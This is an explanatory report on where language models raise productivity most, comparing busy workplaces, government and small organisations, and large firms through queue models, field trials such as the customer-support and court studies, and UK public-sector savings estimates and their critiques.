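# Where language models raise productivity most: busy workplaces, government and small organisations, or large firms

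## Busy workplaces, underused settings and what counts as a productivity gain

Language models are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, summarise, draft and answer questions. Employers buy AI assistants built on these models in the hope of raising productivity, which means getting more output of the same quality per hour of work or per unit of cost. The assistants save time on many tasks, but whether the organisation then gets more done seems to depend heavily on the workplace.

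Some large spending decisions depend partly on where language models raise productivity most. A finance ministry with a fixed sum for AI could spend it on courts with long delays, an assistant for every civil servant, or help for small firms, and a company has the same kind of choice between its departments. Watson, Hoskins and Ortega-Argilés (2025), in *Public Sector Productivity*, point out that the public sector makes up about 20% of the UK's GDP, so even a modest gain there would matter to the whole economy. The Productivity Institute's *An Old Challenge in the New Era* (2025) cites two costly British failures, the NHS National Programme for IT and the Post Office's Horizon system, and warns of similar failures if public bodies buy AI without the skills to find and fix what holds up their work.

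### Two scales

Arguments about where language models raise productivity most tend to confuse two facts about a workplace. The first is how much work is waiting relative to capacity, which is the greatest number of cases, calls or documents that the current staff and tools could sustainably finish in a given period. This ranges from a large backlog to slack, which is working time that current demand doesn't need. The second is how much people there already use AI compared with what their tasks would allow. An underused setting is a workplace far below that level.

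Crossing the two scales gives four cases.

| | AI already in wide use | Hardly any AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Much work waiting** | Busy call centre | Backlogged court |
| **Little work waiting** | Large software firm | Quiet policy office |

In a busy call centre, an agent who finishes early takes the next customer. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), still one of the best-known studies in the field, followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies.

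A backlogged court is the most important case for separating how busy a workplace is from how little it has used AI, because it is both busy and new to AI. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked in courts of roughly this kind for *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT for Pakistan's trial courts and ran a randomised trial with 1,559 judges in 118 courts. If a court like this speeds up after it gets an assistant, the reason could be that cases were waiting or that nobody there had used AI before. To tell which, one would have to compare the court with a busy workplace that already used AI, or with a quiet one that didn't.

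Staff in a quiet policy office have no queue of cases waiting. They write emails, briefings and reports. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries and found that these tasks were also the most common uses of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that create text or images). An official who saves twenty minutes on a briefing may write a better one or go home earlier, but the number of briefings will be the same either way.

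The software firm's place in the table is debatable. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pools three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company. It reports a 26% gain from a coding assistant, with a standard error of about 10 points. Such firms usually keep a long list of features they would like to build. Whether that list counts as a backlog is partly a matter of judgement, since managers can lengthen or shorten it at will and no customer is waiting.

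Position on the AI scale also depends on whether one measures individual adoption, by workers on their own initiative, or organisational adoption, which the employer provides or approves. Individual adoption can be much higher. In the EU countries that Esnaashari and colleagues covered, 65% of respondents used generative AI, but only 19% reported that their organisation had adopted AI.

### From minutes saved to value for the public

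Several things have to happen before a faster task produces a benefit that people outside the office would notice. Court clerks, for example, check default judgments, the rulings a creditor wins when the debtor never answers the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with courthouse attorneys and judges to design an assistant for this task. It cut users' time by up to 34% on the legal requirements that need the most searching through documents.

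Suppose, generously, that the 34% time saving held for the whole check. An hour's checking would then take about 40 minutes, and a clerk who did nothing else could check about 50% more cases (1 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.5). But if checking takes only a quarter of the clerk's day and the rest goes to other work on the same cases, the clerk saves 8.5% of the day and can handle about 9% more cases. If every judgment must then wait for one overworked judge to sign it, the judge is the bottleneck, so throughput doesn't rise at all and the clerk's saved time goes unused.

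Higher throughput shortens the backlog only if the court finishes cases faster than new ones arrive, and a shorter backlog is good for the public only if the decisions are sound. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted default judgment. They found major defects that should have ruled out judgment in 4% of the cases, inconsistencies that called for a smaller sum in 10%, and errors that needed correcting before judgment in 32%. Processing such cases faster with the same mistakes would not help debtors. The assistant also cut errors by up to 62%, which may well matter more than the time it saved.

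Different kinds of study measure different points along this path, and much of the disagreement about AI and productivity comes from comparing results across those points.

A laboratory task, in which people do a set piece of work with and without the tool, cleanly measures time and errors on that task, but it doesn't measure what happens to any time saved.

Self-reports cover a wider range of workers but are less reliable. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers, asking separately about hours and output, with output reported roughly as a current level relative to 100 before generative AI. Those who had used the tools in the previous week reported working time 3.8% lower on average, which comes to 1.4% across the whole workforce, and about half of them reported savings close to zero. The correlation between time saved and change in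 output was 0.008, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. The correlation may understate the real link, because both answers come from memory and recall errors push a correlation towards zero. Official records point the same way, although they cover earnings and hours rather than output. In a review for the International Labour Organization, *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) describe Danish data in which workers reported saving about 3% of their hours, while the records showed no detectable change in earnings or hours within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

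The public sector survey by Esnaashari and colleagues shows a similar gap. Among AI users, 79% thought the technology had made them more productive, but only 29% thought it had raised what their employer expected of them. The second figure would probably be higher if managers were turning the saved time into extra work. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they probably use AI more than public servants in general.

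Administrative records, the logs an organisation keeps anyway, measure throughput directly and don't depend on workers' memory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them to show that agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. That figure goes a step beyond minutes saved because it measures output, but it doesn't show how long customers waited, or whether the company served more of them or paid for fewer hours.

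For a business, company accounts come closest to measuring value. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026) reports field experiments that added generative AI to seven workflows at an online retailer and measured the effect on revenue. But a retailer can raise its revenue by taking customers from a rival, in which case the economy gains less than the retailer does. Revenue also can't be used to measure productivity in a court or a benefits office.

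### Counting output that nobody buys

When a bakery sells bread, statisticians multiply the number of loaves by their price. Prices let them combine bread and cakes in one total and give a rough sign of quality. Courts, schools and border posts mostly charge nothing or far less than cost, so their prices can't serve either purpose. Some services don't even have an identifiable customer. Watson and colleagues give the example of policing, which makes a whole community marginally safer.

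The traditional approach is to assume that output equals inputs. If a department spends 5% more in real terms, statisticians record 5% more output, so productivity growth is zero by definition. A better approach is to count activities, such as pupils taught or operations performed, and then adjust for quality using exam results, survival rates or waiting times. But good grades depend on pupils' homes and motivation as well as their schools, and a careless adjustment gives the school all the credit.

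The Office for National Statistics, or ONS, counted 61.9% of UK public service output directly in 2023, in its annual figures of March 2026. Immigration, defence and a large "other" category, which includes general public services, still followed the old convention. This has an odd consequence for AI. If an assistant let asylum caseworkers decide twice as many claims with the same staff, the national figures would show no productivity growth whatever. Much of the work of a quiet policy office is invisible in the same way. (The ONS plans to develop direct measures for immigration as a priority.)

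A public service can do more work while its measured productivity falls. This happened in 2023 in public order and safety, which covers courts, prisons, probation and fire services. Activity rose by 2.9%, mainly because of courts and prisons, but output fell by 4.7% after the quality adjustment, partly because large court backlogs meant slower justice. Inputs rose, so measured productivity fell even more, by 9.1%.

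The ONS estimated in November 2023 that total public service productivity had grown by an average of 0.2% a year from 1997 to 2019. It declined slowly until 2010 and then recovered, growing by 0.7% a year in the decade to 2019. Productivity rose by 1.4% in 2023 but remained 4.1% below its pre-pandemic level. The latest ONS figures, published in November 2026, provisionally put growth at 0.7% in 2024, 0.5% in 2025 and 0.3% in the year to June 2026. Productivity in 2025 was 2.9% below its 2019 level.

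The slowdown doesn't show whether AI is raising productivity in government. These figures compare output with all inputs, including equipment and bought-in services, so a new software licence counts as a cost immediately. The provisional estimates also leave out changes in quality after 2023, so they would not yet reflect quicker justice in 2025. The 95% interval for 2025 runs from −1.9% to +2.9%, so even if a saving of 1.4% of working hours, the Korean figure, went entirely into extra services, the gain could be too small to detect.

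### What the trials add up to, and how old their tools are

The average effect on a single task is better established. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined more than 1,000 estimates from 45 studies and found an average gain of about 17%. They stress that this is a gain on the task, and a job contains many tasks. The estimates vary very widely. Measures of quantity showed gains of about 22.5% and measures of quality about 8%, though the quality gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One standard correction for publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish positive results, lowers the 17% to 7.4%, while another leaves it unchanged. Coupé and Wu prefer the higher figure.

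Coupé and Wu also compared experiments with quasi-experiments, which use events the researchers did not arrange, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Quasi-experiments usually observe people in their ordinary work, where gains might be smaller. Experiments showed a stronger link between AI use and productivity, but only when they measured it as a correlation. In percentage terms, the difference was about one point and not significant. The percentage data covered 33 experiments and 8 quasi-experiments, so this is weak evidence that gains shrink outside experiments.

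Newer reviews report effects as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations and can't be converted into output per hour. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) gives a moderate gain of 0.33 from 16 estimates that vary a great deal. The largest review, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026), drew on 420 papers and found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53. However, in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Some of the available gain may therefore come from handing whole tasks to AI, which trials of assistants don't test.

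Nearly all of this evidence concerns old tools. The call centre in the Brynjolfsson study introduced its assistant mostly between November 2020 and February 2021, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI*. The coding assistant at Microsoft and Accenture suggested completions as developers typed. In May 2025, Coupé and Wu reported that they had tried using ChatGPT to extract estimates from tables, "with mixed success". By October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had used AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of steps on their own, to do nearly all of their review. With minimal human involvement, the agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed and extracted 1,955 results.

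The published estimates of task effects are therefore probably too low for current systems. Evidence about the later steps should stay accurate for longer, because whether a judge is overworked or a manager can use extra briefings depends on the organisation. It will still become somewhat outdated, since an agent that takes over a whole stage can remove one bottleneck and expose the next.

There are three views on where language models will raise productivity most. The first is that the largest gains will be in busy workplaces, because saved time becomes output only when more work is waiting. The second is that they will be in government and small organisations, where plenty of suitable work is still done with little or no AI. The third is that they will be in large firms, which can best afford the complementary investment (training, data, software and reorganised work) that the technology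 needs before it raises productivity.

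## The case that gains appear where work is already waiting

The argument for putting language models into busy workplaces first is that an office can only finish cases it has received. This applies to any tool that adds capacity. A simple queue model shows how much the gains can differ between busier and less busy workplaces.

### Three offices with the same assistant

Suppose three offices can each decide 100 cases a day, and an assistant raises the capacity of each to 110. The quiet office receives 60 cases a day, the nearly full office receives 95, and the overloaded office receives 105 and starts with 1,000 cases waiting.

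| | Arrivals a day | Output before | Output after | Average time in the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1/40 of a day, then 1/50 |
| **Nearly full** | 95 | 95 | 95 | 1/5 of a day, then 1/15 |
| **Overloaded** | 105 | 100 | 110 for 200 days, then 105 | 10 days and rising, then falling to 1/5 of a day |

In the simplest queue model, if an office can keep up with its cases, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is 1/(capacity − arrivals). In the quiet office, this falls from 1/40 to 1/50 of an eight-hour day, or from 12 minutes to just under 10, which hardly anyone would notice.

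In the nearly full office, the time falls from 96 minutes to 32 because the gap between capacity and arrivals triples, from 5 cases a day to 15. Output stays at 95 cases a day, so a study that counted only finished cases would find no effect, even though customers had gained a great deal.

The formula doesn't apply to the overloaded office at first, because its backlog is growing by 5 cases a day. With the assistant, the office decides 110 cases a day, so the backlog of 1,000 shrinks by 5 a day and is nearly gone after 200 days. About 20 cases would still be in the office on an average day, because arrivals are random. Output then settles at 105 cases a day, the number that arrive.

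Over those 200 days the overloaded office decides 22,000 cases instead of 20,000. Half of the extra 2,000 come from the old backlog, and the other half are new cases that would otherwise have been added to it. The gain is 10% until the backlog is cleared and 5% from then on. With the same assistant and staff, the measured gain would therefore be twice as large in the first six months as it would be two years later.

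### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes that the office handles one case at a time, that cases arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that the time each case takes is also random, with many short cases and a few long ones. The example also assumes that nobody gives up waiting, no later stage delays cases, AI doesn't bring in more cases, and staff work at the same pace however long the queue is.

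The assumption about pace is doubtful. *What's in a Queue?* (2026) reviews research on how people respond to workload, and the most common finding is that they work faster when it's busier, although they may tire and slow down under very high loads. So staff in the overloaded office may already have been hurrying. If they use the assistant partly to slow to a bearable pace, capacity will rise by less than 10%.

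The simple model also ignores mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add them by supposing that an assistant drafts, a person reviews the draft, and some errors slip through and come back later as extra work. This matters because waiting time depends on how much cases vary as well as on how long they take on average. For randomly arriving cases, the average wait before work begins is

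wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per case,

where ρ is the share of capacity in use and c² measures how much the time per case varies relative to its average. A few very long cases can hold up everyone behind them.

In one illustration, a case takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, the review takes half an hour, but 15% of cases come back and need another two hours and twenty minutes on average. The average time per case falls to 51 minutes, but the times vary much more. With these numbers, AI lengthens waits in an office that uses less than about 76% of its capacity and shortens them in a busier one.

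For the quiet office, at 60% load, the formula gives a wait of 50 minutes without AI and an hour with it. The longer wait cancels out the 9 minutes saved on the work itself. For the nearly full office, at 95% load, the wait falls from about ten and a half hours to four. Accounting for mistakes therefore strengthens the case for busy workplaces. But the numbers are illustrative, and an assistant that made fewer serious mistakes would help the quiet office too.

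Bartolucci and Vivo also show why a busy office might use AI less carefully. Every minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays all the cases behind it. A reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm of a missed error will therefore let more drafts through unchecked as the queue grows, even without being lazy or trusting the AI too much. An overloaded court could therefore speed up partly by letting more mistakes through, and some of those would never add to its workload later because the losing party didn't appeal.

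Finally, staff have to use the assistant often enough. If the 10% gain in capacity requires using it on every case, the condition Bartolucci and Vivo derive implies that the overloaded office must use it on just over half of its cases to stop the backlog from growing.

### How much of the case gets faster

An assistant usually speeds up one part of a case. Suppose drafting takes 30% of the staff time on each case and the assistant halves it. Staff time per case then falls by 15%, and capacity rises by about 18% (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). Even if drafting took no time, capacity would rise by only 43%, because the other 70% of the work would remain. If a shortage of hearing rooms is what limits the court, it decides no more cases than before.

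Breast screening in Norway is an example, although the AI in question reads images and isn't a language model. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and Norway is short of breast radiologists. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimated the effect of replacing one of the two with AI. This would halve the reading, but reading took up only 9% of the radiologists' working time, so the saving would be 4.5%, or about 3.3 person-years across all 16 centres. If the AI led radiologists to recall 5.5% of women for further tests instead of 3.2%, the extra assessments would take about 4.6 person-years, more than the time saved on reading.

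The saved time also has to come in blocks long enough for another task. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians with a scribe spent 15.9% less time on notes than a control group. That saved 1.8 minutes per appointment, which isn't enough time to see another waiting patient, and the number of appointments a month didn't differ between the groups.

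*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* found that physicians who adopted scribes had 0.80 more patient encounters a week than those who didn't. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, in which adopting a scribe was associated with 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system per eight scheduled hours. Over five such days, that is 67 minutes, enough for about three more appointments if each takes 20 minutes. The physicians in the first study therefore perhaps turned a quarter of the saved time into visits. I wouldn't rely on that fraction, because the two studies covered different doctors and some of the saved minutes may have fallen in the evening.

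### Why the gain showed up in customer support

The leading private-sector example is a study of customer support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. The agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat for a large American company that sells business software to small firms. A chat lasted about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong.

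The assistant was a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, trained further on the company's past chats, with extra weight on those of its best agents. It suggested replies and linked to internal documents. Agents could ignore its suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

The company assigned the assistant at random only in a small pilot. Otherwise, it introduced the assistant gradually, because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had records of 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got access during the study. They compared how each agent's results changed after getting access with how results changed over the same months among agents without it, and allowed for each agent's time in the job.

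Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, and those agents were already somewhat better. The assistant appeared to raise resolutions per hour by 24%, but correcting for differences between individual agents reduced the gain to 15%, or 0.30 more resolved issues per hour on a base of 1.97. Managers could still have picked agents who were about to improve anyway, but a check based on when each agent's team first got access gave a larger effect, and the pilot, with about 50 workers, gave a similar one.

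Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, which alone would let an agent handle about 9% more chats. The rest of the gain came mostly from agents handling more chats at the same time. The share of issues resolved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customer satisfaction barely changed, so the agents don't seem to have gained speed by doing worse work.

The gains varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change and did slightly worse on resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Less experienced agents also gained more, and those with two months in the job did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months did without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who therefore had less to learn from it.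 Agents seem to have retained some of what they learned, since those who had used the assistant for a few months remained faster when it broke down, though the data on breakdowns are noisy.

Saved time could easily turn into output at this company. It assigned each chat to an available agent, so no manager had to find work for someone who finished early. Each chat was a small unit of work that one agent could usually finish without waiting for anyone else.

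But the 15% gain is in output per agent, and customers determine the total number of chats. When agents share a queue, a faster agent may take chats that a slower colleague would have handled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that, if demand stayed the same, the company could have met it with 12% fewer working hours. That would still be a productivity gain, but it would appear as a lower wage bill.

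A steady stream of customers doesn't guarantee a gain of this size. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,940 recently hired agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Access to an AI assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, but it shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat, so there was little time to save at that stage. Agents also used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

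### The same tool under heavy and light workloads

A proper test of the argument would give the same tool to similar workers with different amounts of work waiting. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that did this, with an algorithm that wasn't a language model. Roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, recommended jokes to simulated customers. They saw how each customer had rated four jokes and chose one of eight others to recommend. Some could ask an algorithm for its choice.

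In Snyder and colleagues' experiment, customers arrived at random and waited in a visible line. According to the published instructions, one came every eight seconds on average in the high-load version with the better algorithm, and participants earned more for good recommendations and short waits. Customers got through faster than they did without an algorithm only when the load was high and the algorithm was good. In the other versions, participants didn't speed up, although they would have earned more by doing so. They could take the algorithm's advice and still spend time deciding whether to take it.

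This is a different reason to expect gains in busy places. The queue model assumes that the assistant makes everyone 10% faster and only the consequences differ, whereas in the experiment pressure also affected how much faster people became. But recommending jokes in five-minute rounds is very different from deciding asylum claims, and agents at Alibaba used the assistant less when they were handling more chats at once, which points the other way. Ni and colleagues didn't randomly assign the number of chats, so this may reflect which agents had the most chats, but it's also plausible that very busy agents have no time to read suggestions.

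No field study seems to have compared the same language model in similar workplaces with heavy and light workloads. The court studies from Pakistan and Brazil show what happened in busy courts, but they have no quiet courts for comparison, so we can't tell how much the backlog mattered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer support data might have shown whether the assistant helped more in busy periods such as tax season, but they adjusted for those periods to keep them from distorting the average effect, and their main results don't include that comparison. Any company with a year of similar records could compare the assistant's effect in busy and quiet months.

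### What a quiet workplace can do with saved time

Slack could explain why workers report saving time but nobody can find the extra output, as in the Korean survey and the Danish records. The same pattern would appear if the savings came in two-minute pieces, if a later stage was full, or if people with plenty to do took longer breaks. If slack is the reason, output should rise once more work arrives, but it won't if a later stage, such as a hearing room, is already full.

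The main objection to the whole argument is that a quiet workplace can benefit without extra cases, by employing fewer people, doing the work better or offering something new. After getting the assistant, the quiet office with 60 arrivals a day could cut its staff hours by 9%, which would bring its capacity back to 100. It would decide the same 60 cases just as quickly, and its output per hour would be 10% higher. An overloaded office gains as much in output per hour while it works through its backlog, but it does not keep the full 10% afterwards, as the quiet office does.

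The usual reply is that staff working through a queue get their next task automatically, but when an official finishes a briefing early, somebody has to decide how to put the time to better use. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports a trial with 6,000 office workers whose results are consistent with this. In its first year, an AI tool mainly changed things people could change on their own, such as time spent on email, and had little effect on things that required coordination.

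The quiet office also had 40% of its capacity unused before it adopted the assistant, which raises that to about 45%. If its managers had wanted to cut staff or start a new service, they could have done so already. They may keep the slack to cope with sudden peaks, or perhaps nobody has checked how much there is. Small savings are also hard to put to use, because in an office of five people, 9% of staff hours is less than half a job.

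This reply is strongest for policy offices and weakest for call centres. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that about 60% of contact centre agents leave each year, so a company that needs 12% fewer hours can reduce its staff to match within months by hiring fewer replacements. A manager has to choose to do this, but call centre managers make that choice all the time.

Gains in busy workplaces also depend on management decisions. If a finance ministry responds to the assistant by cutting the overloaded office's staff by 9%, capacity returns to 100 cases a day. The ministry saves money, but the backlog keeps growing by five cases a day.

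## The case that government and small organisations could gain most

The case for government and small organisations depends more on how much of their work people still do without AI than on how much work is waiting. Its best-known advocates are British. The Tony Blair Institute's *The potential impact of AI on the public sector workforce* estimates that AI could save about a fifth of public sector working time. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counted 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year between the public and central government, and judged 84% of them highly automatable. The largest claim comes from the government, whose *State of digital government review* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) describes "over £45 billion per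 year of unrealised savings and productivity benefits" from full digitisation.

### From paperwork to faster decisions

Tony Blair made this case in a radio interview in July 2024, quoted in ITPro's *Tony Blair thinks AI is a silver bullet for public sector efficiency*: "Government's all about process. You can automate a lot of these processes". When Straub and colleagues listed the tasks behind 201 government services, the most common were sorting and filing information and checking the accuracy of what applicants had sent in. A later Turing study used a survey of how public servants spend their time to estimate that generative AI could support about 41% of their working hours (Werner, 2025, *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*). Small firms and charities have much the same paperwork, and often the owner or director does it.

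Specialist help is also scarce. Digital and data staff make up about 5% of the civil service, and the government wants 10% by 2030, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). A six-person charity usually has no analyst or lawyer, so without a language model, work that a large company could give to an in-house expert often doesn't get done.

Starting late also means that the easiest gains are still available. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), guidance for officials who write business cases, counts more than 7,100 government services. People have to download a form and post it to use 68% of them, although most of these services probably have few users.

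Advocates add that a language model doesn't need a large IT project, because staff can open an account and start the same day. It can also be very cheap. Hill (2026) notes in *Why we need a Scaling State* that in 2025 the US government signed deals that gave every federal agency ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for $1 a year each, and Gemini for 47 cents.

The benefits also reach people outside the office. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* values a shorter wait as the number of days saved times the daily value of having the service. If 100,000 people got a permit ten days sooner, and each day was worth £5 to them, the benefit would be £5 million, none of which would appear in the permit office's accounts.

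This last step relies on the argument for busy workplaces. A permit office can save people ten days only if they were waiting at least that long, and the wait usually comes from a backlog or a slow later stage.

The framework's own success stories also don't separate the two arguments. Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity, brought in an AI system that reportedly cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000 and waits from 24 hours to under a minute. The gains could be this large because the charity had automated little before, or because people were waiting for a reply. Telford and Wrekin Council's chatbot led to a 35% drop in calls. The government chose these cases as examples of success, and its summaries don't show how often people got the right answer.

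### What is in the £45 billion

Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* examined a minister's note to Parliament's science committee. The note divided the £45 billion into £36 billion from simplifying and automating work, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. (The parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.) Officials had studied central government, the NHS and the police, then scaled the results up to the whole public sector. The £36 billion was the low end of a range that reached £72 billion. The note gave no date for the savings, and the government had yet to work out what the projects would cost.

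Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She said that some gains were easy, but that many were spread across a large number of projects in which a year and a half of investment might save 1%.

It is also unclear how much of the £45 billion is cashable, meaning that the public body could spend less. The government said "a sizable proportion" was, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). Asked why the 2025 Spending Review had left the figure out, the Treasury called it a long-term estimate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The Spending Review did plan almost £14 billion of efficiency gains in public services by 2028–29, according to the IFS, a public finance research institute. That is less than a third of the £45 billion, and it covers efficiency gains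 of every kind.

### How a job advert becomes a saving

The government has explained its calculations in more detail for the civil service, where it now estimates potential savings of £6.3 billion a year. The method comes from *Beyond Automation*, by Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025). Most of them worked at the Government Digital Service, part of DSIT.

Ledingham and colleagues gave 193,497 civil service job adverts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from October 2024. The model extracted about 1.5 million tasks and scored each from 0 to 1 for exposure to AI. The researchers assumed that AI would take over every task that scored at least 0.7.

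Adverts don't give the time each task takes, so the team estimated it from the order of the tasks. Hiring managers had said that they tended to list important tasks first, so the team gave each task three quarters as much time as the one before. Giving all tasks equal time made little difference to the total.

One advert for a visa processing job listed six tasks. Claude scored processing visit visas at 0.8 and remote printing for casework at 0.9. These tasks came first and second, so the method assigned them 53% of the working week. The salary was £38,680, so the productivity gain was about £20,500. Deciding complex visa applications scored 0.6 and so added nothing, although a language model might well speed that up too.

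If high-scoring tasks filled at least 80% of a job, Ledingham and colleagues assumed that the post could go and counted its whole salary as a saving. About 34,000 posts met this condition, for a total of £1.1 billion. A further 392,000 would lose only some of their tasks. That would free 5.2 million hours a week, worth £5.2 billion a year at the salaries of the people concerned. (The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* repeats both numbers but omits "a week", which would value an hour of an official's time at £1,000. The correct figure is about £19.)

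The £5.2 billion is therefore the cost of some working hours, and its value to the public depends on what officials do with them. Ledingham and colleagues asked Claude to choose the most productive remaining task for each job. Based on its choices, the average official would spend 91 more minutes a week on stakeholder engagement, 72 more on team leadership and 97 fewer on data analysis. The estimate values the extra time at full salary, much as national statisticians assume that output equals inputs when they can't measure a service directly. But people outside the office may not notice the extra stakeholder engagement. Ledingham and colleagues also accept that if workers take the saved time as leisure, "no productivity benefits will arise".

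The formula also doesn't subtract the cost of buying the software or checking its work. On the other hand, it leaves out pensions and employer taxes, which can add as much as 40% to a salary, and any gains from tasks that AI would speed up without taking over. If AI also took over the medium-scoring tasks, the productivity gain would rise to about £10 billion.

### A minute on each transaction

Straub and colleagues started from services instead of jobs. They found 377 central government services that together handled about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these were checks on whether a vehicle was taxed. They excluded services that only provide information, and some they couldn't classify, which left 201 in which officials had to make a decision. These 201 services accounted for the 143 million transactions.

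People rather than a language model judged these tasks. The researchers read each service's web pages, worked out what officials would have to do, and matched it to tasks from an international list of occupations. Earlier research had sorted such tasks into routine and non-routine. The researchers classed a service as highly automatable if at least 75% of its tasks were routine. They did not involve the officials who ran the services, and they assumed that every task took equally long.

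Straub and colleagues then calculated that saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually. At the average civil service salary of about £40,000, that is worth just under £50 million, or roughly a hundredth of the £5.2 billion. Saving half an hour on each would be worth about £1.4 billion. The one-minute saving is only an illustration, and the value depends almost entirely on the minutes saved per transaction.

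The count is also weak evidence about language models. Straub and colleagues treated a task as routine if a programmer could write explicit rules for it. Ordinary software could therefore do much of this work, and they didn't measure how much it was doing already. All 20 services of the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency were classed as routine, and some of them probably already needed little human work. Language models might matter more for services that weren't routine. Of 20 less routine services, including applications for benefits and visas, the researchers judged that 14 had medium potential for generative AI and one had high potential.

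But 143 million is far too low as a measure of public sector paperwork. It excludes councils, the police and the NHS, as well as the work of maintaining a benefit or licence once someone has it.

### Turning time into money

The Tony Blair Institute is more explicit about where the money would come from. It separates out 2.3 million workers in stretched professions, such as doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers, and assumes they would use the saved time to work less unpaid overtime and provide a better service. Excluding them leaves a potential saving of a sixth of public sector working time, which the institute estimates would cut the wage bill by £41 billion a year if the government used AI as fully as possible. The government would first have to pay for technology, better data, training and redundancies. *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*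 (Dunton, 2024) reports that the institute expected about 1.15 million job losses over two decades.

On these assumptions, AI saves money in the less busy parts of the public sector. Where staff are busiest, it improves services but doesn't save on wages. A finance minister should therefore put AI in the less busy parts to cut spending, or in the busiest parts to shorten waits.

The institute extrapolated further in its estimate for local government. It mapped one council's work and found that AI could automate or improve at least 26% of tasks, a gain of £30 million a year. From this it estimated a gain of up to £8 billion for England and Wales, as UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government* describes.

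### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

In May 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a briefing on claims like these. The institute found that most studies measured time or money saved and didn't examine whether services got better or fairer. Many also left out the lifetime cost of the technology, or what else the money could have bought. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, quotes the institute's warning that one estimate can help justify spending billions and "lock in technology choices for years to come".

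Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* highlights the circularity of using language models to judge which tasks language models can do. The £6.3 billion estimate has this problem, but the circularity doesn't necessarily inflate it. Language models have improved a lot since October 2024, so Claude's scores may now be too low for many tasks. Valuing the freed time at full salary seems to me a more serious weakness, because better models wouldn't fix it.

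The briefing also criticises the AI industry's influence on research. Google Cloud, for example, commissioned a study that surveyed 415 public sector workers and suggested savings of up to £38 billion a year by 2030, as Google's *AI could be the key* reports. In *Measuring up*, Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, adds that in some surveys people can report how much time AI saved them but not that a task took longer.

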